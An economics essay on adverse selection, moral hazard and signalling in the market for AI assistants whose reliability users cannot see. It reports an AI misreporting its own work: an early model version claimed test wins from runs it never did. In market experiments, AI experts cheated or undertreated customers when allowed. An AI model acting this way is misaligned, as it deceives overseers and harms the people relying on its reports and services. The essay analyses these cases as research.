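# Adverse selection in the market for AI assistants when users cannot observe reliability

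## What a user can and cannot see about an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and does tasks in ordinary language. Its answers are sometimes wrong, and people choosing between assistants mostly cannot tell how often. Economists have studied such markets since 1970, when George Akerlof published a model of used-car sales in which sellers know the faults of their cars and buyers do not. These markets risk adverse selection, in which good products leave the market, or nobody ever builds them, because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. An assistant that answers every question confidently may win users from one that sometimes responds that it does not know, even where the second would serve them better.

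Suppose someone asks two assistants for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. One confidently names a day, and the other replies that it does not know. The confident answer may be a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement that an assistant presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a similar test by Kalai and his colleagues, in which a widely used chatbot gave three different dates for his birthday, all wrong. The same chatbot also gave three wrong titles for his doctoral dissertation.

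A user knows an AI assistant's price and brand and can see how fluent, fast and long its reply is and what tone it takes, but can't see how likely the reply is to be wrong. A blind guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of being right, yet it can read exactly like a well-supported fact. Repeating the question can expose the guess if the assistant gives a different date, but a user who asks once sees only one date, stated confidently.

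### The parts of reliability

Reliability covers how often an assistant's answers are correct and how well it flags or withholds those likely to be wrong. Accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A calibrated assistant is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

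These can diverge even when assistants have the same knowledge. Suppose three assistants that know the same things get the same 100 questions. Their best answer has a 90% chance of being right on 80 of the questions and a 20% chance on the other 20.

| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 24 | 0 | 90% on every answer |
| B | 72 | 8 | 20 | 90% on the 80 answers it gives |
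| C | 76 | 24 | 0 | 90% on 80 answers, 20% on the other 20 |

A's accuracy is four points higher than B's, but A makes three times as many errors. The whole difference comes from the answering threshold, which is the lowest probability of being right at which an assistant answers instead of abstaining. C guesses as often as A, but C's user knows which 20 answers to check.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. OpenAI compared two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A table of accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, two small open models tied on accuracy at 38.8%, but one hallucinated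 on 30% of questions and the other on 59%. The first abstained on roughly 30% of questions and the second on fewer than 3%.

The pattern persists in the newest models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 hard questions from fields such as law, health and software. The models cannot search the web, and they are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the autumn 2026 results, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis as *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22 of every 100 questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and its other published figures imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. These are not error rates for everyday use,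 since the questions are difficult by design and ordinary assistants can often search the web.

A buyer who compares hallucination rates from two companies may be comparing different quantities. OpenAI used the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, while Artificial Analysis uses it for wrong answers as a share of the questions the model failed to get right. Fable 5.1's rate on this test is about 22% by OpenAI's definition and close to 70% by Artificial Analysis's.

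A model that abstains more is not always more reliable. Three of the models in *KGHaluBench* declined about half of the questions or more, so they are of limited use. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model refusing every question would score zero on their index, and in 2025 that score would have ranked fourth among 36 models.

### Before use, after use, or never

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before purchase, as with the colour of a coat, and an experience good once they have used it. They cannot judge a credence good even after using it. For example, a patient who recovers after treatment seldom knows whether the treatment was necessary.

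Because many of an assistant's answers are free, it is more useful to ask whether the user can judge an answer before acting on it than before paying for it. Code is often close to a search good, because a programmer can run it before relying on it and see whether it works. But code that runs may still have a hidden security flaw, and to that extent it is a credence good. A restaurant recommendation is an experience good, because the user can judge it after eating there. A legal or medical answer is usually a credence good. If an assistant wrongly tells a tenant that a clause in the lease is unenforceable, the tenant may give up a claim or press one on that basis and never discover the error.

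This last kind of use is already common. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study, treats markets for expert services as credence goods markets and notes that people now get medical, financial and legal advice from language models. *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024), a post on an economics blog, suggests that for most non-expert users the models are credence goods in all uses. That seems too strong for code and restaurant recommendations, but it fits the uses where mistakes do the most damage.

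An AI assistant is all three kinds of good at once, under one name and in the same tone. A user who has watched it write working code all week may well trust it about a drug interaction, but success on tasks users can check is weak evidence about the answers they cannot check. Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models across their six subject areas came from three different companies, and that high general ability did not reliably go with a low hallucination rate.

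### The market, and who knows what

Three companies serve most users. Sensor Tower, a market-research firm, put ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users in 2026, Gemini at 662 million and Claude at 245 million, according to the Chinese news report *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (IT之家, 2026). At the end of May their shares were 46.4%, 27.7% and 10.3%. ChatGPT had never before held less than half, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026), and Sensor Tower linked the drop to people switching between assistants. ChatGPT's lead is larger when measured by visits. Graphite estimated that it took more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Many people have evidently tried a rival, but ChatGPT still gets most of the traffic.

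Most users pay nothing. Claude had the highest share of paying users in the industry, at 13%. All three companies offer a free tier and flat monthly subscriptions, and businesses that build on the models generally pay for the amount of text a model reads and writes. A typical user can therefore learn very little about quality from price, which is zero at all three companies. Buyers who subscribe or pay by use are charged as much for a wrong answer as for a right one of the same length. A free tier lets users try an assistant, but trying a credence good does not reveal its quality.

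Providers know much more than users do. They run many tests before each release, mostly in-house, and they can look inside the model. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its testers had found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an early version of Mythos 5.1 that rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game while working in a chat where it could not run code. It reported that the new version had won decisively in its test runs, though it had run none. The user would have seen only that claim, but Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and at the point where the model made the claim, the tool's output included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

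The same document compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. The newer model abstained less, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. Anthropic published the comparison, but a user who upgraded would struggle to notice the change from a few weeks of conversation.

Publishing evaluation results narrows the gap between what developers and users know, but outsiders still have trouble interpreting the numbers. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes a public web page where OpenAI has posted results such as hallucination rates since May 2025. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The reported hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies,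 then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact set-up and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. That may well be true, but the change of 2.2 percentage points is larger than the lower figure itself. Two Stanford researchers also told Forlini that the accompanying technical document omitted the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot judge how much of the change was noise.

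Providers can also study real conversations at scale, which users cannot do. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult exchanges with users, and warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. The tests cover harmful content rather than factual mistakes, but they show that the company can choose which conversations to study and which results to publish, while each user sees only their own conversations. Erlei, Cau and colleagues note in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) that providers generally have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide unfavourable information.

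Providers also have limited knowledge of how reliable their assistants are. A company can estimate well how its model does on questions with known answers, but much less well how it does in actual use. No one at OpenAI, for example, routinely learns whether a user's rash cleared up or whether a tenant was right about a lease.

### Two problems from one blind spot

Adverse selection is one of two problems caused by hidden reliability. It arises because assistants already differ in quality when a user chooses among them. If careful assistants cost more to build and users cannot recognise them, the extra spending attracts no extra customers. Because three companies hold about 84% of users, adverse selection is more likely to eliminate individual models than whole firms. A provider might choose not to release the more cautious of two versions of its own model, and the public would never know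 that version had existed.

Moral hazard is a seller's temptation to cut quality or effort that the buyer cannot observe. It arises because the provider still decides, after the user has signed up, how much to spend on checking. That includes how long the model works on each question, whether it looks up sources, and how much it is trained to recognise questions it can't answer reliably. Forlini came across one such setting. OpenAI's announcement gave scores at maximum effort, and the company acknowledged that one cybersecurity score for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. This shows that effort is adjustable and that a published score may come from a different setting from the one a customer gets, though it is not evidence that OpenAI skimps on ordinary users.

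How much either problem matters depends on two quantities that vary by use. The first is the harm of a wrong answer, L, measured in units of the benefit of a right one. L may be about 1 for a restaurant tip, because a bad dinner is roughly as unwelcome as a good one is welcome, but it could run into the hundreds for a drug dose. The second is the detection rate, d, which is the share of wrong answers that users notice. It is high for code with a good set of tests and low for most legal and medical advice, so users are often least likely to notice errors in the uses where errors do the most harm.

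Assistants A and B from the table show the effect of d. Suppose L is 1, so that each wrong answer cancels one right answer. A is then worth 76 minus 24, or 52, and B is worth 72 minus 8, or 64. If users notice only one error in four and take the rest for good answers, A appears to have given 94 good answers and 6 bad ones, for a value of 88. B appears to have given 78 good answers and 2 bad ones, for a value of 76, and it also said "I don't know" twenty times. A looks better than B, although it is worth less, whenever users notice fewer than five errors in eight.

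## How hidden reliability lets poor assistants displace good ones

Users who overrate a careless assistant will choose it too often. But in George Akerlof's 1970 model, good products can disappear from a market even when buyers judge the average quality correctly.

Suppose users value a reliable assistant at $30 a month and an unreliable one at $10. The reliable one costs $20 per user to supply, and the unreliable one costs $5. Both are worth supplying because their value to the user exceeds their cost. This surplus is $10 a month for the reliable assistant and $5 for the unreliable one. If users could tell the two apart, a provider could sell the reliable assistant for, say, $24, leaving the user $6 better off and earning $4 itself.

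Suppose a reliable assistant is worth $30 to users and an unreliable one $10. Users who cannot tell them apart will pay the same for either. If a share q of the assistants on offer is reliable, users will pay at most the average value, which is 30q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 20q dollars. A reliable provider needs at least $20, so it stays in the market only while q is at least one half.

| Reliable share (q) | Most a user will pay | Reliable provider's margin | Unreliable provider's margin |
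|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $26 | $6 | $21 |
| 60% | $22 | $2 | $17 |
| 50% | $20 | $0 | $15 |
| 40% | $18 | −$2 | $13 |
| 0% | $10 | none left | $5 |

At 40%, reliable providers lose money on every user even at the highest price they can get, so they leave. Users realise that only the unreliable assistants remain and will now pay no more than $10. These assistants are the lemons, low-quality products that buyers cannot distinguish from good ones at purchase.

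In a market of 100 users, 40 of whom have reliable assistants, the surplus is $700 a month before the reliable providers leave. It falls to $500 if those 40 users switch to unreliable assistants, and to $300 if they stop using assistants. Unreliable providers are also worse off, because the most they can charge drops from $18 to $10.

The table also shows a moral hazard problem. While both kinds of assistant are on sale, an unreliable provider earns $15 more per user than a reliable one. A provider that can choose how careful to be has an incentive to be less careful, so the share of reliable assistants may fall from its initial 80%.

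Real assistants come in many grades, a case that Zhang, Zhou and Sun (2026) model in *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance*. In each round, buyers will pay at most a fixed multiple of the average quality, and sellers whose goods are worth more than that leave. Suppose goods are worth anything from $0 to $100, in equal numbers at every level, and buyers will pay 1.5 times the average. The average is $50, so buyers pay up to $75, and everyone with something better to sell leaves. The average then falls to $37.50 and the highest price buyers will pay falls to about $56, and so on until almost nothing is left. To prevent this, buyers would have to be willing to pay more than twice the average. A minimum standard makes it much easier to prevent. If the worst goods on sale are worth $20, the same buyers sustain a market with an average quality of $40. Zhang and colleagues also show that the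 average can fall faster where quality varies more. This is relevant to assistants because those of equal accuracy can differ twofold in how often they hallucinate.

### How well the used-car model fits AI

Costs are the biggest difference. In the example, a provider that leaves the market saves $20 per user. But much of the cost of making an assistant reliable is fixed, since the provider pays for things such as research and training once, however many people use the assistant. Suppose instead that serving either assistant costs $5 per user, and that the other $15 is the reliable provider's development cost divided among its users. At a price of $18, this provider does not cover its full costs, but it receives $13 a month more from each user than it spends serving them, so it stays in the market.

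The damage occurs when the company plans its next model. Spending another $15 per user would improve reliability, but users cannot see that improvement and will not pay for it. The company spends the money on something they can see instead, and nobody builds the reliable successor. Outsiders notice no change because the same company still sells an assistant with the same name.

Some costs, such as looking up sources, rise with use, and a provider can cut them without waiting for a new model.

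Akerlof's mechanism works through price, but most users of AI assistants pay nothing. They will stay with any assistant that seems worth the time it takes, so a poor assistant can survive at a price of zero when it would fail at $10. Providers of free assistants compete for users instead of revenue, but they gain neither users nor revenue from reliability that users can't observe.

A large company should have more reason to invest in reliability than Akerlof's sellers, who are each too small to affect average quality. ChatGPT had about 46% of the market in May 2026. If users know only the average quality of all assistants, a company with market share s that makes its whole service reliable raises what users will pay by $20 × s. It recovers the extra $15 per user only if s is above 75%, and a company with 46% would get back about $9. But users also know the brands, and if repeat purchases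 teach them which ones to trust, even a small company has a reason to invest.

A private car seller has one car, but an AI company sells several grades of assistant at once and sets a price for each. It can reserve its most reliable version for customers who test what they buy and give everyone else a cheaper one. Adverse selection would then make the free tier less reliable, while the company prospered and its best model sold well.

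Akerlof also assumed that sellers know which goods are lemons. *A Market for Lemons?* (Obschonka and Lévesque, 2024) applies his model to academic papers that rely on AI methods, where researchers may miss flaws in their own work. AI companies fall between these cases because they know their test results better than their assistants' error rates in everyday use. A provider that doesn't know its assistant is better than average has no reason to withdraw it, but it also can't advertise that advantage.

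Too little investment in reliability therefore looks more likely than a wave of bankruptcies among careful AI companies, and it is much harder to detect.

### Buyers who run their own tests

Businesses can counter this problem by testing assistants. A company choosing one for its support desk can run 500 old customer questions through three models and count the errors. In the example, a reliable assistant is worth $20 a month more per person than an unreliable one. For a firm with 1,000 staff, that is $240,000 a year, easily enough to pay for a serious test. Testing may also protect people who don't test. If a provider sells everyone the same model, the buyers who test will leave when it gets worse, so the provider has to keep it good for everyone.

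That protection is incomplete. An office of five has only $1,200 a year at stake, which won't pay for much testing. Providers can also tell a large corporate customer from someone with a free account, and can give them different models. And a buyer can only grade answers it already knows, so a law firm can test an assistant on settled law but not on the unsettled questions where it most needs help.

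A test also covers only the model that answered on the day. Businesses usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software exchange text with another's. The host could later switch to a cheaper model, a practice that researchers call model substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether customers could detect it. They compared four open models with compressed versions, which need less memory and cost less to run. Programs they trained to tell the outputs apart were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. When asked about themselves, the models could name their family and developer, but they gave their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

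Cai and colleagues showed which model substitutions customers would miss, but they did not catch any company making one. A compressed model that nobody can distinguish from the original may also be nearly as good.

Detection has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the model the host claims to run. The audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. When a host used another model for 10% of its answers, the audit had at least a 69% chance of catching it in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It falsely flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. But the auditor has to run the claimed model on its own machine, so the audit works for models that anyone can download, not for the private ones behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one setting, it also never caught a host that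 used an older release of the same model for 10% of its answers, even with 400 requests.

### Customers who can never check

In 2006 Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer published the standard model of markets for credence goods, such as most legal and medical advice. The sellers are experts, such as doctors and mechanics, who both diagnose a problem and sell the solution. An expert can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the customer needs (overtreatment) or charge for work that nobody did (overcharging).

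The economist Alexander Erlei uses a version with simple numbers in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*. A customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and solving it is worth 10 points. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 points and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 points and solves only the small problem. A customer who stays out of the market keeps 1.6 points.

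With no rules, a selfish expert always does the cheap job and bills for the expensive one. Customers expect this. Their 50% chance of a solution is worth 5 on average, so they will buy only if the price is about 3 or less. Competition among the experts pushes the price down to 3, at which a customer gains 2 and an expert gains 1. But it doesn't stop the cheating, and every customer with a big problem still pays for a treatment that fails.

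In theory, either of two rules can fix this market. Liability obliges the expert to solve the customer's problem. Experts still bill every job as a big one, but competition drives the price down to 5. Verifiability lets customers see which treatment they received, so the expert cannot charge for the other one. An expert can then show honest intentions by charging 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. The expert earns 1 either way and so has no reason to cheat, and customers who understand this will choose that expert. Under either rule, total gains in a market of four experts and four customers double from 12 to 24.

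These ideas carry over to AI fairly directly.

| Term | At a repair shop | At an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | A quick fix for a serious fault | A cheaper model, or less reasoning, for a hard question |
| Overtreatment | A new engine for a loose wire | Long, billable reasoning about an easy question |
| Overcharging | A bill for parts that nobody fitted | A bill for text that the model never produced |
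| Verifiability | The customer sees the parts | The customer can confirm which model ran and how much work it did |
| Liability | The shop must fix the car | The provider bears the cost of a wrong answer |

How customers pay affects which kind of cheating is most tempting. A flat subscription brings in the same money however much work the provider does on each question, so it rewards undertreatment. Businesses that use an API generally pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Every extra token the provider reports brings in more money, which rewards overtreatment and overcharging.

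### Cheaper models behind familiar names

The clearest published evidence of undertreatment concerns resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often at a discount and in countries where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, so this market resembles Akerlof's used-car market much more closely than the market for ChatGPT does.

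The researchers then audited eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 46%, the answers matched the fingerprint of a different model from the one on sale. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it came within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions but scored only 3% on competition mathematics, against 14% for GPT-4o-mini. A customer who tested it only on the science questions would have seen little difference.

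The 46% figure probably overstates the cheating. In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute. The fingerprinting method was also wrong in 4% of trials where the researchers knew the right answer. And model substitution does not explain the worst result. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through each reseller, although its fingerprint matched the right model at all three. The researchers could not establish why the resellers' answers were so much worse.

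These findings cover three resellers and don't show whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic substitutes models. Even when hosts are honest, customers who buy the same model from two companies can get different products. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of companies that offered the same model but openly declared different numerical precision. From eight answers, its test could distinguish the two hosts of one Qwen model perfectly, and the two hosts of a DeepSeek model somewhat better than chance. Each pair differed in both host and precision, so either could explain the differences.

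### Padded bills and unneeded work

Overcharging can be even harder to notice, because it leaves the answer untouched. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can build the same word from different tokens. It might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four and charges twice as much. In experiments with a small open model, a provider could inflate bills by up to 11.2% while reporting only tokens that the model could plausibly have produced. The gain depended on how freely the model could choose unusual tokens, falling to 0.3% under the strictest setting.

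Competition strengthens the temptation to over-report tokens. Suppose one company reports its tokens honestly, and a rival advertises a price per token that is 20% lower but reports 25% more tokens. Both collect the same amount for the same answer, but the rival looks cheaper and wins the customers. Artola Velasco and colleagues showed that over-reporting would be profitable, but gave no evidence that any provider does it. They propose charging by the character, which customers can count for themselves.

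Customers cannot count the characters in text they never see. Many models reason at length before they answer, and most large providers show only a summary of that reasoning or none at all. OpenAI and Google charge for these hidden tokens, according to documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). *CoIn* (2025) notes that hidden tokens often account for most of the cost. Its auditing system detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%, but it relies on a trusted third party.

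Overtreatment is possible even when a provider counts tokens honestly. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) gives the example of a provider that adds an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can" to a customer's question. The model does the extra work, and the customer pays for it whether or not it helps.

Overtreatment can happen even when customers know exactly what they are getting. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or reason for longer and reach 90% at a cost of $1. The provider charges 25% above cost, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents.

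| | Value to customer | Price | Customer's gain | Provider's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | $1.40 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Long reasoning | $1.80 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The provider chooses long reasoning because it earns four times as much, and the customer stays because the only rival is even worse. In experiments with open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that a market of this kind was up to 19% inefficient relative to the best total gain available. Stronger competition would help, since a rival that offered the customer a gain of $0.60 would take the business. Overtreatment is the least worrying of these practices for reliability, because the customer in the example overpays but gets more accurate answers.

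### Language models as sellers and customers

Erlei's experiments put language models into the credence goods market with the 10-point problems. Each market had four experts and four customers, who met only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, played the experts. The customers were either the same model or people whose pay depended on the result. For comparison, Erlei also ran markets in which people played both roles.

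When Claude played both customers and experts, every customer approached an expert if there was a liability rule, and none did in any market without one. Human customers were more trusting than Claude. Without any rules, 44% to 50% of them approached an AI expert, compared with 66% who approached a human one.

The table compares markets where people bought from human experts with markets where they bought from Claude, which had instructions to maximise its own earnings. Efficiency is the group's income as a share of the highest possible income. The last two columns show the change for each group when AI experts replaced human ones.

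| Rule | Efficiency, human experts | Efficiency, AI experts | Change in customers' income | Change in experts' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% | −4.5 | +1.2 |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | −4.6 | +0.5 |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | −3.3 | +6.6 |

Without liability, customers of the AI experts would have done better if they had stayed out of the market. Four customers who stayed out would have kept 6.4 points between them, while four who faced AI experts ended up with an average total of 3.6 points in the markets without rules and 5.2 under verifiability. Claude cheated whenever the rules allowed it, and about 30% of the human experts intended to cheat at least one customer.

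Under verifiability, the AI experts mostly did not set prices that made honesty pay, although competition among four rival sellers should have led them to. Under liability, they often charged around 8, as a monopolist would, although competition should have driven the price down to 5.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran similar all-AI markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, some of which lasted 16 rounds. Competition among selfish experts lowered prices over the first few rounds, and from the fourth round on almost every customer was buying. But the experts still planned to undertreat nearly every customer with a big problem, and the markets produced about $15 a round out of a possible $24. The AI customers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the margins that would have revealed an expert's incentives. When they could recognise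 individual experts from round to round, they did even worse, earning $55 over the whole game when they would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. With experts that had no stated goal, recognition made customers better off.

People may not make better sellers than language models over repeated rounds. Erlei and Meub compare their results with a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, in which human sellers undertreated 73% of the customers with big problems. The selfish GPT-5.1 sellers undertreated all such customers but charged less, about 3.9 on average compared with the human sellers' 5.4. Their customers earned 2.5 per round, roughly twice as much as the human sellers' customers.

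Simulated markets are useful for testing whether a rule works when buyers and sellers don't reason as the theory assumes, and verifiability did badly on that test. But they are weak evidence about AI companies, because in the real market the company sets the prices and decides how much work goes into each answer, while the assistant only answers. Claude's cheating in a game for points is little evidence of how Anthropic behaves, or of how Claude answers a medical question. The models' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. Both still tended to cheat when given no goal, but in markets without rules they were mostly honest when told to maximise the total for both sides. Newer models may behave differently.

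Erlei's last experiment, which is closer to a real business decision, let human experts delegate their pricing and treatment choices to Claude and select its goal. In markets without rules, efficiency was 52% when customers could not see that goal and 74% when they could. The share of customers who chose a purely selfish AI expert fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who chose one that maximised the joint gain rose from 20% to 58%. The experts had made their choices without knowing that customers might see them, so the whole improvement came from customers choosing differently among the same experts.

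## Why users take confidence as a sign of accuracy

A provider with a reliable assistant would like to prove its reliability to users who cannot check it. Economists call an act that could do this a signal. Michael Spence's 1973 model showed that a believable signal must cost a poor seller more than a good one, by enough that only the good seller finds it worth sending.

### When buyers can believe a signal

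Spence's example was education. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they think are productive and 1 to everyone else, and that a year of study takes effort equivalent to 1 in wages for a less productive worker and 0.5 for a productive one. If employers pay the higher wage to anyone who completes a year and a half, a productive worker enrols, because the effort of 0.75 is less than the 1 gained in wages. A less productive worker doesn't, because the effort would be 1.5. Employers can then use the diploma to tell the two groups apart, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

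In the earlier example, users valued a reliable assistant at $30 a month and an unreliable one at $10, so an unreliable provider could gain up to $20 a month per user by appearing reliable. To distinguish the two, a signal would have to cost the reliable provider less than that and the unreliable one more. A promise to pay for mistakes might work, since an error-prone assistant would trigger more payments. A confident tone does not, because having a model write "I am sure" costs either provider no more than having it write "I am not sure". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had older OpenAI and Google models explain their answers in a sure, a somewhat sure and an unsure voice. A short instruction produced each voice, regardless of how likely the model was to be right.

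Suppose that 60% of assistants are reliable and all of them sound confident, and that a share u of the unreliable ones also sound confident. By Bayes' rule, a user should then put the chance that a confident-sounding assistant is reliable at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4u).

| Unreliable assistants that sound sure (u) | Chance that a sure-sounding assistant is reliable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 50% | 75% |
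| 100% | 60% |

At the top of the table, users can tell good assistants from bad ones by their tone. But an unreliable provider can gain customers by making its assistant sound sure, at no cost, so all of them do it and u rises to 100%. Both kinds of assistant then sound the same, and the user's belief that an assistant is reliable stays at 60%, where it was before the assistant answered. A user who still treats a confident tone as a sign of reliability will pay up to $30 for something worth $22 on average.

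Abstention is harder to fake well. Assistant B in the first section declined the 20 questions in 100 that it was likely to get wrong, and gave up only 4 right answers. An assistant that knows as much but can't tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong could decline 20 questions at random, but it would give up about 15 right answers. The worse assistant therefore loses more by abstaining, as Spence's condition requires. But users see 20 refusals either way, and can tell the two assistants apart only if they notice that B gets 90% of its remaining answers right and the other gets 76%.

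### What people learn from each other's confidence

*Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2022) cites a 1982 review which found that people's confidence usually correlates with their later performance, though not strongly, probably because competence produces both. A language model's tone, however, depends on its training and instructions, and doesn't necessarily reflect how well it does on similar questions.

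People also rely on confidence even when it doesn't indicate ability. Moore and Bazerman describe an experiment in which Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Moore told some participants that they had done very well on a maths test and others that they had done poorly. The two groups performed about equally on a second test. Observers bet money on the confident group even though they knew that the researchers had assigned the confidence at random.

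People tend to take confidence as a sign of accuracy, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence made the adviser seem more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, affected how many correct judgments students thought the adviser had made.

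The preference can reverse when listeners learn of a mistake. In two experiments that Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007, an error hurt the credibility of witnesses who had been confident about it more than that of witnesses who had expressed doubt. Afterwards, the less confident witness could seem more credible. Sunita Sah, Moore and Robert MacCoun found the same penalty for advisers in 2013, but only where listeners could easily learn how accurate the adviser had been. When that information was missing or expensive, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were right. Listeners were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser sounded confident.

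The penalty for false confidence therefore depends on the detection rate, d, and false confidence may itself lower d by discouraging people from checking. Moore and Bazerman warn that rival political candidates can enter a "confidence arms race" that ends with everyone expressing maximal confidence and voters learning nothing from it, as in the bottom row of the table.

### Wording and length

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well users can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Across their experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a person gave a right answer a higher chance than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. On the same measure, the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations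 scored 59% to 60%, so most of the information in those probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong did not reach users.

A second experiment varied the explanations. People had the most confidence in answers that began "I am sure", less in "somewhat sure" ones, and the least in "not sure" ones. Length separately affected confidence, which was highest for long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), lower for short ones (24 to 34 words), and lowest for a bare nine-word statement. People were no better at spotting errors with the extra words, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

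Exact phrasing can decide whether people use an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people never relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but did so 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Its figures for different openings are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences between phrases may therefore be noise, but the gap between 0% and 96% is too large to be explained that way.

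*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of whether hedging helps users and whether they like it. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were free to look things up. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the engine's answers and changed nothing else. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but...").

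| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the engine | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | – |
| Confidence in its answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Participant's own answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Desire to use the engine (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges raised users' accuracy by nine percentage points but made them less willing to use the engine. A company that asked users whether they preferred the hedged or unhedged version would therefore pick the unhedged one, which left them with more wrong answers. Impersonal hedges made no statistically significant difference on any of these measures. People without the AI were the most accurate, but 93% of them searched the web, and the engine was no more accurate than chance.

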